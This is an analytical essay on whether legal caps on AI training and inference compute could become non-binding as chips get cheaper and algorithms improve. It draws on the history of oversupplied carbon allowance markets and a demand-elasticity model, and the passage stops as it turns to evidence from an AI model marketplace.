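# Non-binding compute caps: could cheaper compute repeat the failure of oversupplied carbon allowances?

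## Compute caps and what makes a cap bind

A compute cap is a legal or treaty limit on the amount of computing power, or "compute", that developers may use to train or run artificial intelligence (AI). Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, that governments can deny people access to chips, and that a few companies dominate key steps in making them. Data and algorithms are much easier to share, which makes them much harder to control.

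Sastry and colleagues also listed progress in hardware and algorithms among the things that could undermine such controls. The result could resemble what happened in several carbon markets, where governments issued more emission permits than firms turned out to need and the permits became nearly worthless. Chips get cheaper every year and AI algorithms improve, so a compute cap that seems strict today might end up constraining developers very little. A cap can also constrain every developer while AI systems still grow more capable, which is a separate problem that people easily confuse with the first.

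### Operations, chips and algorithms

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Large counts are written in powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. FLOP measures the amount of work, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip does it. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare the amount to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed would then be the reading on the speedometer. A law has to choose between the two measures, because a slow chip that runs for a year can do as much work as a fast one that runs for a week.

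Developers use computation in two phases. In training, a program adjusts the billions of internal numbers that make up a model until the model does well on a huge body of examples. In inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. Training takes a great deal of computation once, while each use of the model takes little, but the uses can add up to a similar total. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that a typical chatbot query takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP on a large model, and that OpenAI, with some 2.5 billion prompts a day, uses around 10²⁷ FLOP a year on inference.

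Price-performance is the number of operations that a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Nvidia's recent GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 cost at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

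Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of computation yields, relative to a base year. It can improve without any change in hardware or the price of computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less computation to train than the earlier GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range of tests. The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain than the rate of hardware progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a gain of about 3.2 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. It bases this estimate on the falling price of running freely downloadable models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the contribution of better hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year,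 which would compound to between 9-fold and 3,600-fold over two years.

Effective compute is the number of operations a developer uses multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, with algorithms three times as efficient as those of the base year, amounts to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. Regulators can count the operations directly, but the efficiency figure is an estimate.

### Caps, allowances and the price of an allowance

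In a cap-and-trade scheme, a regulator limits the total quantity of something, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, and issues that number of allowances, each a permit for one unit. At the end of the period, every firm must hold an allowance for each unit it used or pay a heavy penalty. Firms may buy and sell allowances, and many schemes let them bank spare ones for later years. The regulator can auction the allowances or give them away. Bornstein and Bedi note that the European Union, China, California and South Korea all hand out free allowances, mainly to discourage firms from moving to places with laxer rules. A free allowance still has a market price, since its owner could sell it instead of using it.

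The price of an allowance comes from scarcity. Suppose firms want to emit 120 tonnes and the regulator has issued 100 one-tonne allowances. Firms that find it expensive to cut emissions bid for allowances, and the price rises until other firms would rather cut 20 tonnes than pay. Those 20 tonnes are abatement, a reduction that would not have happened without the cap. Now suppose firms want to emit only 90 tonnes. Ten allowances have no use this year, their owners compete to sell them, and the price falls towards zero. Economists call this oversupply, meaning there are more allowances in circulation than users need at a price near zero. Banking allowances for later years can keep the price somewhat above zero, because owners who expect scarcity later will not sell for nothing.

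### Binding, slack and effective

Let D be the amount of compute users would choose in a given period without a cap, and let C be the cap. The cap is *binding* if C is less than D. Some demand then goes unmet, and allowances have a positive price. The cap is *slack* if C is equal to or greater than D. It then changes nothing, and allowances are worth little. A slack cap can become binding later. The blogger felipecalerof notes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a compute cap set too high may have little impact until companies grow into it.

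Suppose lawmakers adopt a cap to keep an outcome, such as national emissions or the capability of AI systems, at or below a level L. The cap is *effective* in a given period if the outcome would have exceeded L without it and stays within L because of it. A slack cap therefore cannot be effective, but a binding cap can easily fail to be. For carbon, the difference between binding and effective is small because the law counts the same emissions that warm the planet. For AI, the law counts operations, but the capability they produce also depends on algorithmic efficiency.

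To illustrate the difference, suppose three firms, A, B and C, share 100 allowances, each worth one unit of computation. The regulator wants to hold effective compute at 100 units, measured with year-one algorithms. By year two, algorithms are three times as efficient, close to the annual gain reported above. The last two columns show two ways the firms' demand for computation might have changed.

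| | Year one | Year two, firms want more | Year two, firms want less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units A, B and C would use without a cap | 60 + 50 + 30 = 140 | 80 + 60 + 40 = 180 | 40 + 30 + 20 = 90 |
| Units they use under the cap | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Price of an allowance | $10 | $25 | near zero |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 100 | 300 | 270 |
| Binding? | Yes | Yes | No |
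| Effective at holding capability to 100? | Yes | No | No |

In the middle column, the cap binds more tightly than before. Firms want 180 units but get 100, and the allowance price has more than doubled. Effective compute has still tripled. A regulator who judged the scheme by its allowance price would be pleased with the middle column and alarmed by the right-hand one, although AI capability is slightly higher in the middle. The cap has kept effective compute below the 540 units it would have reached with no cap, but it has missed its target by a wide margin. To hit the target, the regulator would have had to cut the number of allowances to about 33. A ratchet is a rule that makes such cuts over time, at a set or reviewed rate.

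Whether a real cap ended up in the middle column or the right-hand one would depend on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use that follows a one percent fall in price.

### The forms a compute cap can take

The simplest compute cap is a training limit, which forbids any single training run above a stated number of FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the size of the largest runs at the time. A training limit involves no allowances, so there is no allowance price to watch. It binds only developers who would otherwise train something bigger. It also doesn't cap total compute, since a developer may carry out ten runs just under the limit, though not one run of twice the size.

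An aggregate cap limits the total compute that a country, an industry or a firm uses in a period. Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable, bankable "AI Allowances" for inference only, because they argue that a cap on development would damage research. felipecalerof instead proposes a yearly ceiling on the computation each company uses for research and development, plus a training limit so that no company can use its whole budget on one run. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, describes a budget for a single laboratory or research team that resets at intervals, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month.

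Another approach regulates how a firm divides its compute. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Because this limit is a percentage rather than a number of FLOP, the compute a company can spend on making models more capable grows in proportion to its stock of chips, unless the regulator changes the percentages.

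Governments could also limit the chips themselves. Barnett's example is a ceiling of 5,000 trillion FLOP per second on the hardware that one actor may own, which is equivalent to five of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and the AI Futures Project mentions the overall supply of compute as a possible target. Limits on chips restrict the speed of computation, so the total amount depends on how long the chips run. Five H100s running at full speed for a month would use about thirteen times the monthly budget of 10²¹ FLOP that Barnett gives as another example. A limit on the number of chips loosens whenever a faster chip comes out, but a limit in FLOP per second or "H100-equivalents" does not.

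A coverage threshold, like a training limit, is a number of FLOP for a single model, but developers who cross it take on legal duties and may continue training. These duties include reporting, testing a model's capabilities and monitoring incidents. Pistillo and colleagues describe the threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act also contains one. A California bill that also used 10²⁶ passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues combines versions of both a coverage threshold and a training limit: runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ are illegal. The lower threshold is stricter than an ordinary coverage threshold because the authorities could refuse approval.

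### Two aims behind compute caps

Some proposals aim to save energy and widen access to AI. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's daily prompts take about 850,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, and they worry that the price of hardware shuts universities and small companies out of the field. Under their scheme, an efficient small company could sell its spare allowances to a wasteful large one. Capping operations comes close to capping energy use, since every operation takes power. The cap in the middle column of the toy case would therefore succeed at saving energy, because it holds the firms to 100 units, and electricity use stays the same unless the chips use more power per operation.

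Other proposals aim to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. The AI Futures Project wants to reduce existential risk, and felipecalerof wants society to have time to prepare when preparation does the most good. By these aims, the outcome in the same middle column is a failure. felipecalerof points out that the comparison with carbon is also weaker here, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but a FLOP in a leading laboratory's research programme is not interchangeable with a FLOP in a startup.

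### The argument in four steps

Warnings that a fixed number of FLOP will age badly are common among writers who favour limits on compute. *The Closing Window* concludes that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than a training limit allows, the limit has to come down. Barnett thinks that compute governance could become ineffective if algorithms go on improving at their present pace. Both are warnings about effectiveness, and both could come true while developers strain against the limit. The argument from carbon markets makes a stronger prediction, namely that developers will stop noticing the limit at all. Its steps are these:

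1. Where a carbon cap stood above real demand, allowances were cheap and the cap produced no abatement.
2. Cheaper hardware lowers the need for the quantity that a compute cap restricts, much as cheaper wind power lowers the need to burn coal.
3. Better algorithms do the same, because each year a given level of capability takes fewer operations to reach.
4. So a compute cap will drift above demand and stop mattering.

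## How carbon markets came to have too many allowances

The first step of the argument is that allowances were cheap wherever a carbon cap exceeded actual demand, and that such caps cut no emissions. The price history of several large markets supports the first claim. The second is much shakier, because economists who looked for abatement in oversupplied markets have usually found some.

### From an inflated baseline to a surplus

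To set a cap, a regulator needs to know how much firms already emit. Before a scheme starts, there may be no reliable measurements, so the regulator asks the firms. Each firm's free allowances will depend on its answer, so it has a reason to choose the higher figure whenever there is doubt. Suppose a group of plants emits 1,000 tonnes a year but reports 1,060. A regulator who wants a 3% cut takes 3% off the reported figure and issues 1,028 allowances. If emissions would have grown to 1,010 tonnes without the scheme, the plants have 18 more allowances than they need, and the cap doesn't require them to reduce emissions.

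Even if companies report their emissions accurately, a regulator can issue too many allowances, because it sets the cap for future years and has to guess what emissions would be without it. A recession or a fall in the price of gas can push emissions below the cap.

What the surplus does to the price depends on whether owners can keep their spare allowances. If allowances expire, the spare ones are worthless by the end of the period. Under banking, they pass into the next year and add to its supply:

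bank at the end of the year = bank at the start + new allowances − emissions

The table shows a hypothetical cap that starts at 100 and falls by two a year. A recession cuts emissions to 85 in year two, and they only partly recover.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New allowances | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 82 |
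| Emissions | 100 | 85 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Bank at year's end | 0 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 25 | 23 | 19 | 13 | 5 | 5 short |

New allowances drop below emissions in year six, but firms don't run short until year ten, because they use up the old surplus first. One bad year can therefore weaken a cap for most of a decade, even if the regulator keeps lowering it on schedule.

Because allowances can be banked, their price today depends on the price people expect in the future. If people expect an allowance to sell for P in T years and want a yearly return of r for holding it, they will pay about P/(1+r)^T today. An allowance expected to sell for €20 in ten years is worth about €10 now at a 7% return, but just under €5 if buyers demand 15% because they doubt that governments will stand by the cap. A low price can therefore mean that scarcity is far off, or that owners don't trust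 governments to keep the cap.

### Europe's trial period, 2005 to 2007

The European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) covers carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry. It began in 2005 with a three-year trial. Each government drew up a plan that set a national total of allowances and divided it among listed plants, almost entirely for free.

Governments had never needed emissions data for exactly these plants before. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) describes how industries submitted the figures, largely voluntarily and under severe time pressure, knowing that allocations would depend on them. Exaggeration was limited because officials checked the figures against other records where they could, and firms had reason to object to a competitor's inflated claims. The number of years of emissions averaged also varied by country, from two to as many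 as six, and Britain let plants leave out their lowest year. The European Commission, which had to approve the countries' allocation plans, cut them by 290 million allowances over the three years. The surplus would have been much larger without those cuts.

In the spring of 2006 governments published the first verified emissions. The figures below, in millions of tonnes, come from Ellerman and Buchner.

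| | Allowances, 2005 | Emissions, 2005 | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 member states | 2,088 | 2,007 | +3.9% |
| Germany | 495 | 474 | +4.2% |
| Poland | 236 | 205 | +12.8% |
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51.1% |
| Italy | 216 | 225 | −4.4% |
| United Kingdom | 206 | 242 | −17.7% |

The surplus varied widely by country and industry. Lithuanian plants had about twice as many allowances as they needed, while British plants had to buy more. Across the EU, makers of steel, ceramics and paper received at least 15% more than they used, and western Europe's power stations were the only large group that received too few. Governments arguably gave industry extra allowances on purpose. The 3.9% excludes allowances that governments were still holding back for new plants and auctions, which would have roughly doubled the surplus.

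On Monday 24 April 2006, allowances closed at €29.20. The next day, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less than their allocations. Other countries followed, and by Friday the price was €13.35. Traders had been paying a scarcity price for allowances that were not scarce. They had known the number of allowances since the middle of 2005, so the news can only have been about emissions.

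The price settled near €15 for some months, then sank to zero by the end of 2007. It fell that far because owners could not carry trial-period allowances into the next period, as Bayer and Aklin (2020) note in *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*. Meanwhile, contracts for allowances valid from 2008 traded between €15 and €20, according to Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* Both kinds of allowance covered one tonne of carbon dioxide, so the difference in price came entirely from when firms could use them.

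Emissions rose over the trial, from 2.010 billion tonnes in 2005 to 2.026 billion in 2006 (Mondo Visione, *EU emissions trading*, 2007) and 2.050 billion in 2007 (Agence Europe, *2007 verified emissions from EU ETS businesses up slightly*), partly because more plants joined the scheme. In *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (2009), Anderson, Di Maria and Convery estimated what each country would have emitted without the scheme and concluded that governments had over-allocated by 376 million allowances over the three years, or about 6%.

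### The second European surplus

For the next period, 2008 to 2012, the Commission worked from verified emissions. It approved plans that put the total cap 6.5% below 2005 emissions, according to a document from the Council of the EU. Inflated baselines should no longer have mattered much, yet a far larger surplus built up. An allowance cost almost €30 in the middle of 2008. The financial crisis halved the price within months. It then stayed near €15 for two years, and fell again from 2011, to below €5 by the middle of 2013. By the end of that year the surplus had reached about 2.1 billion allowances, more than all the plants in the scheme emitted in a year.

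Outside credits explain a good part of the surplus. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force, rewarded projects that cut emissions in other countries, many of them in the developing world, with credits that European firms could hand in instead of allowances. Each credit a firm used left it with one more allowance to save for later. By the end of 2012 firms had used just over a billion credits, about half the size of the later surplus. They used more than 60% of their credit quota for 2008 to 2020 in the first five years. Koch, Fuss and colleagues explain in *Causes of the EU ETS price drop* that firms hurried because credits had become very cheap and the Commission had announced that it would stop accepting some of the most common kinds from 2013.

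The rest of the surplus arose because emissions came in below the cap. Two popular explanations were the recession, which cut industrial output and electricity use, and government subsidies for wind and solar power, which were meant to meet a separate EU target. Each new wind farm displaced coal or gas power covered by the cap without lowering the cap.

Koch and colleagues tried to measure how much each of these factors moved the price. They compared monthly changes in the allowance price from January 2008 to October 2013 with changes in fuel prices, business confidence, wind and solar output, hydropower and the supply of outside credits. A 1% drop in their index of business confidence was associated with a fall of about 1.2% in the allowance price, while an extra 1% of growth in wind and solar output was associated with a fall of only 0.11% to 0.14%. Earlier simulations had predicted a much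 larger effect from renewables. In one, renewables lowered the price by €46 in 2008 and by over €100 in 2010, although up to then an allowance had never cost much more than €30.

All the factors together explained about 10% of the monthly price changes. Economic conditions accounted for roughly 40% of that explained part, or about 4% of all the price changes, and wind and solar accounted for 23% of it. These shares describe price changes, so they don't measure how much the recession added to the surplus of allowances. The figure for outside credits is weaker still, because Koch and colleagues had data on when the credits were issued but not on when firms used them.

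Koch and colleagues think wind and solar had a small effect because their growth was largely expected. A subsidy for wind power adds to a surplus only to the extent that the people who set the cap failed to allow for it. When the researchers added policy announcements to the model, it explained 44% of the price changes. Some announcements moved the price the wrong way. News of a plan to postpone the sale of 900 million allowances, for example, should have raised the price but coincided with price falls. The researchers take this to mean that traders did not believe the EU would fix the market, though they caution that monthly data are crude for judging the effect of a single day's news.

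### Two American markets

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) has capped carbon dioxide from power stations in the north-eastern United States since 2009. The ten member states set the cap at 188 million short tons a year in the mid-2000s, when their power stations emitted about 184 million. By 2009 emissions had dropped to about 124 million, so the states were issuing about three allowances for every two tons emitted.

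The recession played a part, but the lasting change was a steep fall in the price of natural gas as drillers opened up shale deposits. Power companies ran their gas plants more and their coal and oil plants less. A gas plant emits about 413 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour and a coal plant about 951, on the figures Koch and colleagues use for Europe, so switching from coal to gas more than halved the allowances a company needed for the same amount of electricity. In 2010 the auction price fell to the minimum the states would accept, just under $2 a ton, and stayed there until the end of 2012 while many allowances went unsold. In 2014 the states cut the cap by 45%, to roughly what power stations were then emitting.

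A slack cap in southern California abruptly became binding. The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) started in 1994 and capped emissions of nitrogen oxides and sulphur oxides, which contribute to smog, from nearly 400 plants around Los Angeles. The regulator based each plant's allocation on its busiest recent year, before a recession cut output. In the first year it issued credits for about 40,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, but the plants emitted only about 25,000. Credits were cheap, and many plants bought them instead of installing pollution controls.

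But the regulator had also committed to a steep annual reduction. By 1999 the cap had come down to about 21,000 tons, almost exactly what the plants were emitting. In 2000 it fell to about 17,000 tons, just as California ran short of electricity and the area's gas-fired power stations had to run much harder. The average price of a credit for one ton rose from about $4,000 in 1999 to about $45,000 in 2000. Plants could not save unused credits from one year to the next, and new pollution controls take a year or more to install. In 2001 the regulator took the power stations out of the market.

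RECLAIM went from excess allowances to a crisis without any change in its rules. The cap fell faster than emissions, and after six years it dropped below them. The low allowance price gave plants no sign of the coming shortage and kept them from preparing for it.

### Whether emissions fell anyway

Economists have to estimate abatement, because nobody can observe what firms would have emitted without the scheme. Ellerman and Buchner point out that a surplus doesn't prove that allocation was too generous, because a firm that cuts its emissions in order to sell allowances also has a surplus. To separate generous allocation from abatement, they divided each country's net surplus by the total surplus of its plants that had one. A ratio near 1 means that hardly any plant was short of allowances, which makes generous allocation the likelier explanation. Lithuania's ratio was 1.0. Countries with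 ratios above 0.6 held 29% of all allowances and had a combined surplus of about 100 million.

They then estimated abatement, meaning how far emissions had fallen below what they would otherwise have been. Plants had reported emissions of about 2.08 billion tonnes a year for a period around 2002. Since then, Europe's output had grown, and its carbon emissions per euro of output were falling more slowly than in the 1990s, so emissions should have risen by 1% to 2% a year. That would have brought them to between 2.14 and 2.21 billion tonnes in 2005. Actual emissions were 2.01 billion tonnes, which suggests a reduction of 130 to 200 million tonnes.

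The estimate is vulnerable to errors in the baseline, since the exaggeration that helped create the surplus would also create apparent abatement that never happened. Ellerman and Buchner calculated that their estimated abatement would disappear if the reported baselines were about 6% too high overall, 5% in western Europe and 12% in the east. They thought that unlikely but could not rule it out, and their final range was 50 to 200 million tonnes. Ellerman and Buchner (2008) repeated the exercise with 2006 data added, and I4CE (2013), a French climate-economics institute, gives the result as 50 to 100 million tonnes. Anderson and colleagues used a statistical model and found 107 million tonnes for all three years, or 1.8% of emissions. Slides from the International Energy Agency (IEA) give a three-year total of 210 million tonnes.

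These estimates differ by a factor of two or more, but none of them is zero. The timing suggests that the trial cap cut emissions for as long as traders believed it was binding. Until April 2006 nobody knew there was a surplus. Firms were paying up to €30 a tonne, and a power company that can burn either coal or gas responds to that price even if it later proves to have been a mistake. I4CE also reports estimates by Delarue and colleagues, who put abatement by power companies at 34 to 88 million tonnes in 2005 and only 19 to 59 million in 2006, when the price was lower for most of the year. In Germany, emissions from plants in the scheme rose by 2% in 2007, when allowances cost almost nothing, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Despite rise in German industry's emissions in 2007*.

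That explanation does not work after 2008, since everyone knew about the surplus by then. Bayer and Aklin used generalised synthetic control, which predicts what one group would have done from the behaviour of a comparison group. They fitted a model to emissions inside and outside the scheme in 25 countries, using the years before it began, and projected what the covered sectors would have emitted without a cap. The model allowed for economic output and for shocks, such as the financial crisis, that affected countries differently. After 2008, covered emissions were 11.5% lower than projected (95% confidence interval 5.4% to 16.9%). The saving from 2008 to 2016 was about 1.2 billion tonnes, or 3.8% of all EU emissions. As a check, they ran the same test on transport, which the scheme did not cover, and found no fall.

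Bayer and Aklin think firms were reacting to the price they expected in the future. EU law had made the scheme permanent, and a power station or cement kiln runs for decades, so a company that expected allowances to become expensive had reason to invest in cleaner equipment while allowances were still cheap. On this view, abatement caused some of the surplus, since each tonne not emitted left an allowance unused. Bayer and Aklin did not test this mechanism but inferred it from the reductions and from earlier interviews and surveys in which companies said the scheme affected their investment plans. They say the mechanism would fail without political commitment.

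The comparison group can be criticised because power stations and steelworks differ from the sectors outside the scheme, such as transport and farming. Governments also heavily subsidised wind and solar power in the sector where the scheme had most of its effect. Bayer and Aklin got similar results when they controlled for renewable electricity, but Colmer and colleagues object more fundamentally that it is futile to evaluate emissions trading from national or sectoral totals, because nobody can separate the scheme's effect from everything else that changed at the time.

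Colmer and colleagues compared individual French manufacturers instead. The EU ETS covers any site with boilers and furnaces above 20 megawatts. A firm with one 25-megawatt site and one 5-megawatt site is therefore in the scheme, while a firm with two 15-megawatt sites is not, although both burn the same amount of fuel at full capacity. They paired 149 firms in the scheme with similar firms outside it in the same industry and followed both groups from 1996 to 2012. The two groups' emissions moved together until 2005. Firms in the scheme then emitted 14% less than their counterparts during the trial period and 16% less from 2008 to 2012. They didn't produce less, employ fewer people or import more carbon-intensive materials, which suggests that the emissions hadn't moved abroad.

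Even after matching, the regulated firms emitted about two and a half times as much as their partners in 2000, compared with about 40 times as much before matching. The results also cover only French manufacturing, not the power stations that dominate the scheme. Colmer and colleagues list studies that found reductions in Norway but none in Germany or Lithuania. The French result for the trial period also fits poorly with Bayer and Aklin's estimates, which don't clearly differ from zero until about 2008.

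Even so, the French firms' reductions give some support to the idea that the future price matters. The firms cut emissions by buying cleaner equipment, which is expensive upfront but saves fuel for years. In the model that Colmer and colleagues use to explain the results, firms buy such equipment only if the carbon price is high enough over its life. An expected price of €15 to €20 from 2008 might justify the purchase, though a worthless trial allowance would not.

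A systematic review by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) pooled 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and markets. The average cut in emissions for the EU ETS was 7.3%. Across all schemes it was 10.4%, or 6.8% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. RGGI, where allowances cost about $3 a ton on average, had one of the two largest estimated reductions before the correction and a smaller one after it. It seems unlikely that a $3 price cut emissions more than a $20 price did in Europe. Gas became cheap just as the scheme began, which makes it very hard to estimate what emissions would have been without RGGI, and the states spent much of the auction money on saving energy, which can lower emissions at any allowance price.

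Banking complicates all of these estimates, because an allowance saved this year can be used later. If the cap eventually binds, cuts made during the surplus only postpone emissions, unless governments cancel the spare allowances. The EU has since created a reserve that withdraws some of them. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that oversupplied carbon caps produced no abatement, but not the narrower claim that a cap does nothing once everybody knows it is slack and expects it to stay that way. European firms holding allowances from the trial period were in that position in late 2007, if they ignored the period that was about to start.

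### Five causes of a surplus

The surpluses in these markets had five causes, any of which could also affect other caps on quantity. The causes differ in how long they last and in whether a regulator could have foreseen them.

- **Baseline error.** The regulator starts from inflated or outdated figures, as in Europe's trial period and in RECLAIM. This mostly cures itself once firms have to report verified data, provided the regulator uses the data to reset the cap.
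- **Demand shock.** A recession or a mild winter cuts use of the capped quantity. Nobody can forecast it reliably, and use may recover, but with banking the surplus stays after the shock has passed.
- **Overlapping policy.** Another law reduces the same quantity, as wind and solar subsidies did in Europe. It adds to the surplus only if it does more than the people who set the cap assumed.
- **Outside credits.** Firms meet their obligations with permits that the regulator didn't count in the cap. This is a design choice, and a government can limit or forbid such credits in advance.
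- **Cheaper substitutes.** Something else does the same job with less of the capped quantity, as gas did in place of coal under RGGI. The effect can grow year after year with no natural end, so a fixed cap falls further behind until somebody lowers it.

The argument about compute depends almost entirely on the last of these, with cheaper chips and better algorithms in the place of cheap gas.

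## A model of demand under a compute cap

When power companies in the north-eastern United States switched from coal to gas, they had spare allowances only because their customers didn't respond by using more than twice as much power. But if an AI company halves the computation needed to answer a question, it can charge less, and people may then ask more than twice as many questions. Whether a compute cap ends up above demand therefore depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper.

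### The demand formula

The model describes a yearly aggregate cap. It needs these quantities:

- p is the cost of one operation, counting chips, electricity and buildings.
- A is algorithmic efficiency.
- C is the number of operations used. (In the earlier definition of a binding cap, C stood for the cap. From here on, Q does.)
- e is the elasticity of demand for effective compute. Economists often write elasticities as negative numbers because price and use move in opposite directions, but e is always positive here.
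- k is a scale factor for how much AI people want at any given price.

In the model, users want effective compute, A·C, because they care about what the computation achieves. An operation costs p and yields A units of effective compute, so each unit costs p/A. Better algorithms lower that cost just as cheaper chips do. For example, OpenAI reports that rewriting low-level software helped cut the cost of serving its GPT-5.6 model by 20%, which is equivalent to A rising from 1 to 1.25.

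The demand for effective compute is then

A·C = k · (p/A)^(−e)

The exponent turns a price change into a change in use. If the price of effective compute halves, users want 41% more of it when e is 0.5, twice as much when e is 1, and four times as much when e is 2. Dividing both sides by A gives the number of operations:

C = k · p^(−e) · A^(e−1)

Efficiency has the exponent e − 1 because it affects operations in two opposite ways. It makes AI cheaper, which multiplies demand for effective compute by A^e. It also divides the operations needed for each unit of effective compute by A. The cap is slack whenever the formula gives a C no greater than Q.

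In units where k, p, A and C all equal 1 at the start, a cap of 1.2 is initially 20% above C and does not bind. Suppose p then falls to 0.7 and A rises to 3, roughly a year's change at the rates given earlier for chips and algorithms.

### Cheaper chips, better algorithms and the rebound effect

Because the exponent on p is negative, a fall in the cost of an operation always raises the number of operations people use. If p falls to 0.7 and algorithms stay the same, use rises from 1 to just under 1.2 when e is 0.5, to 1.43 when e is 1, and to 1.71 when e is 1.5. So in this model, the argument from carbon markets is wrong about hardware. A cheaper chip doesn't reduce the number of operations people need in the way that a wind farm reduces the amount of coal a country needs to burn. The closer parallel is cheaper coal, which would make carbon allowances scarcer.

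Better algorithms are more like the wind farm or the gas plant, since they produce the same result with less of the capped quantity. If A rises to 3 and p stays at 1, compute use falls to 0.58 when e is 0.5, doesn't change when e is 1, and rises to 1.73 when e is 1.5. So algorithmic progress can make a cap slack only if e is below 1.

Economists call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency the rebound effect. When A triples, users could get their old results with 0.33 times as many operations. If they use 0.58 times as many instead, the rebound has cancelled about 37% of the saving. If they use 1.73 times as many, the rebound exceeds the saving, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox. Hull and Sattath (2026) explain in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* that William Stanley Jevons observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more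 efficient, because cheaper steam power led factories and railways to expand. In the model, coal corresponds to operations and engine efficiency to A.

Hull and Sattath found almost the same threshold in a different setting. They studied a proposal for Bitcoin miners to replace the deliberately useless computations that now secure the currency with ones that customers want. The miners' rewards would then subsidize computing. If those rewards are small compared with the computing market, total electricity use rises when the elasticity of demand is above about 1.

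### The price of an allowance

Once the cap binds, using an operation costs p plus the price of the allowance, t. Replacing p with p + t in the demand formula, and setting C equal to the cap, gives

Q = k · (p + t)^(−e) · A^(e−1)

Solving for the price that users pay gives

p + t = (k/Q)^(1/e) · A^((e−1)/e)

The cost of hardware does not appear on the right-hand side, so the total price of an operation depends only on the cap, on how much people want AI, and on algorithms. If chips become cheaper while the cap binds, the allowance price rises by as much as the cost falls. With e at 1, users pay 0.83 per operation, of which 0.7 is the cost and 0.13 the allowance. If the cost then fell to 0.6, the allowance would rise to 0.23, and users would still pay 0.83 and use 1.2 units. The saving on hardware would go to the government if it auctioned the allowances, and to the companies if it gave them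 away.

If the formula gives a total price below p, the cap does not bind and t is zero. This happens when e is 0.5, because users would then want 1.2 units only if an operation cost 0.23.

| After p falls to 0.7 and A rises to 3 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations users want without a cap | 0.69 | 1.43 | 2.96 |
| Is a cap of 1.2 binding? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operations used under the cap | 0.69 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
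| Allowance price t | 0 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Total price of an operation | 0.7 | 0.83 | 1.28 |
| Effective compute under the cap | 2.07 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The left-hand and right-hand columns have the same cap, chips and algorithms, and differ only in e. Nearly half the cap goes unused in the left-hand column, while users in the right-hand column pay more per operation than they did before chips became 30% cheaper. Effective compute more than doubles in every column.

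The cap goes from slack to binding at the value of e where users want exactly 1.2 units. Taking logarithms of the demand formula gives 0.357e + 1.099(e − 1) = 0.182, so e is about 0.88. Demand for operations grows when e is above about 0.75, but it doesn't reach the cap until e is about 0.88.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Much of the evidence on how users respond to price comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models through a single connection. Customers pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and the site publishes how many tokens each model processes.

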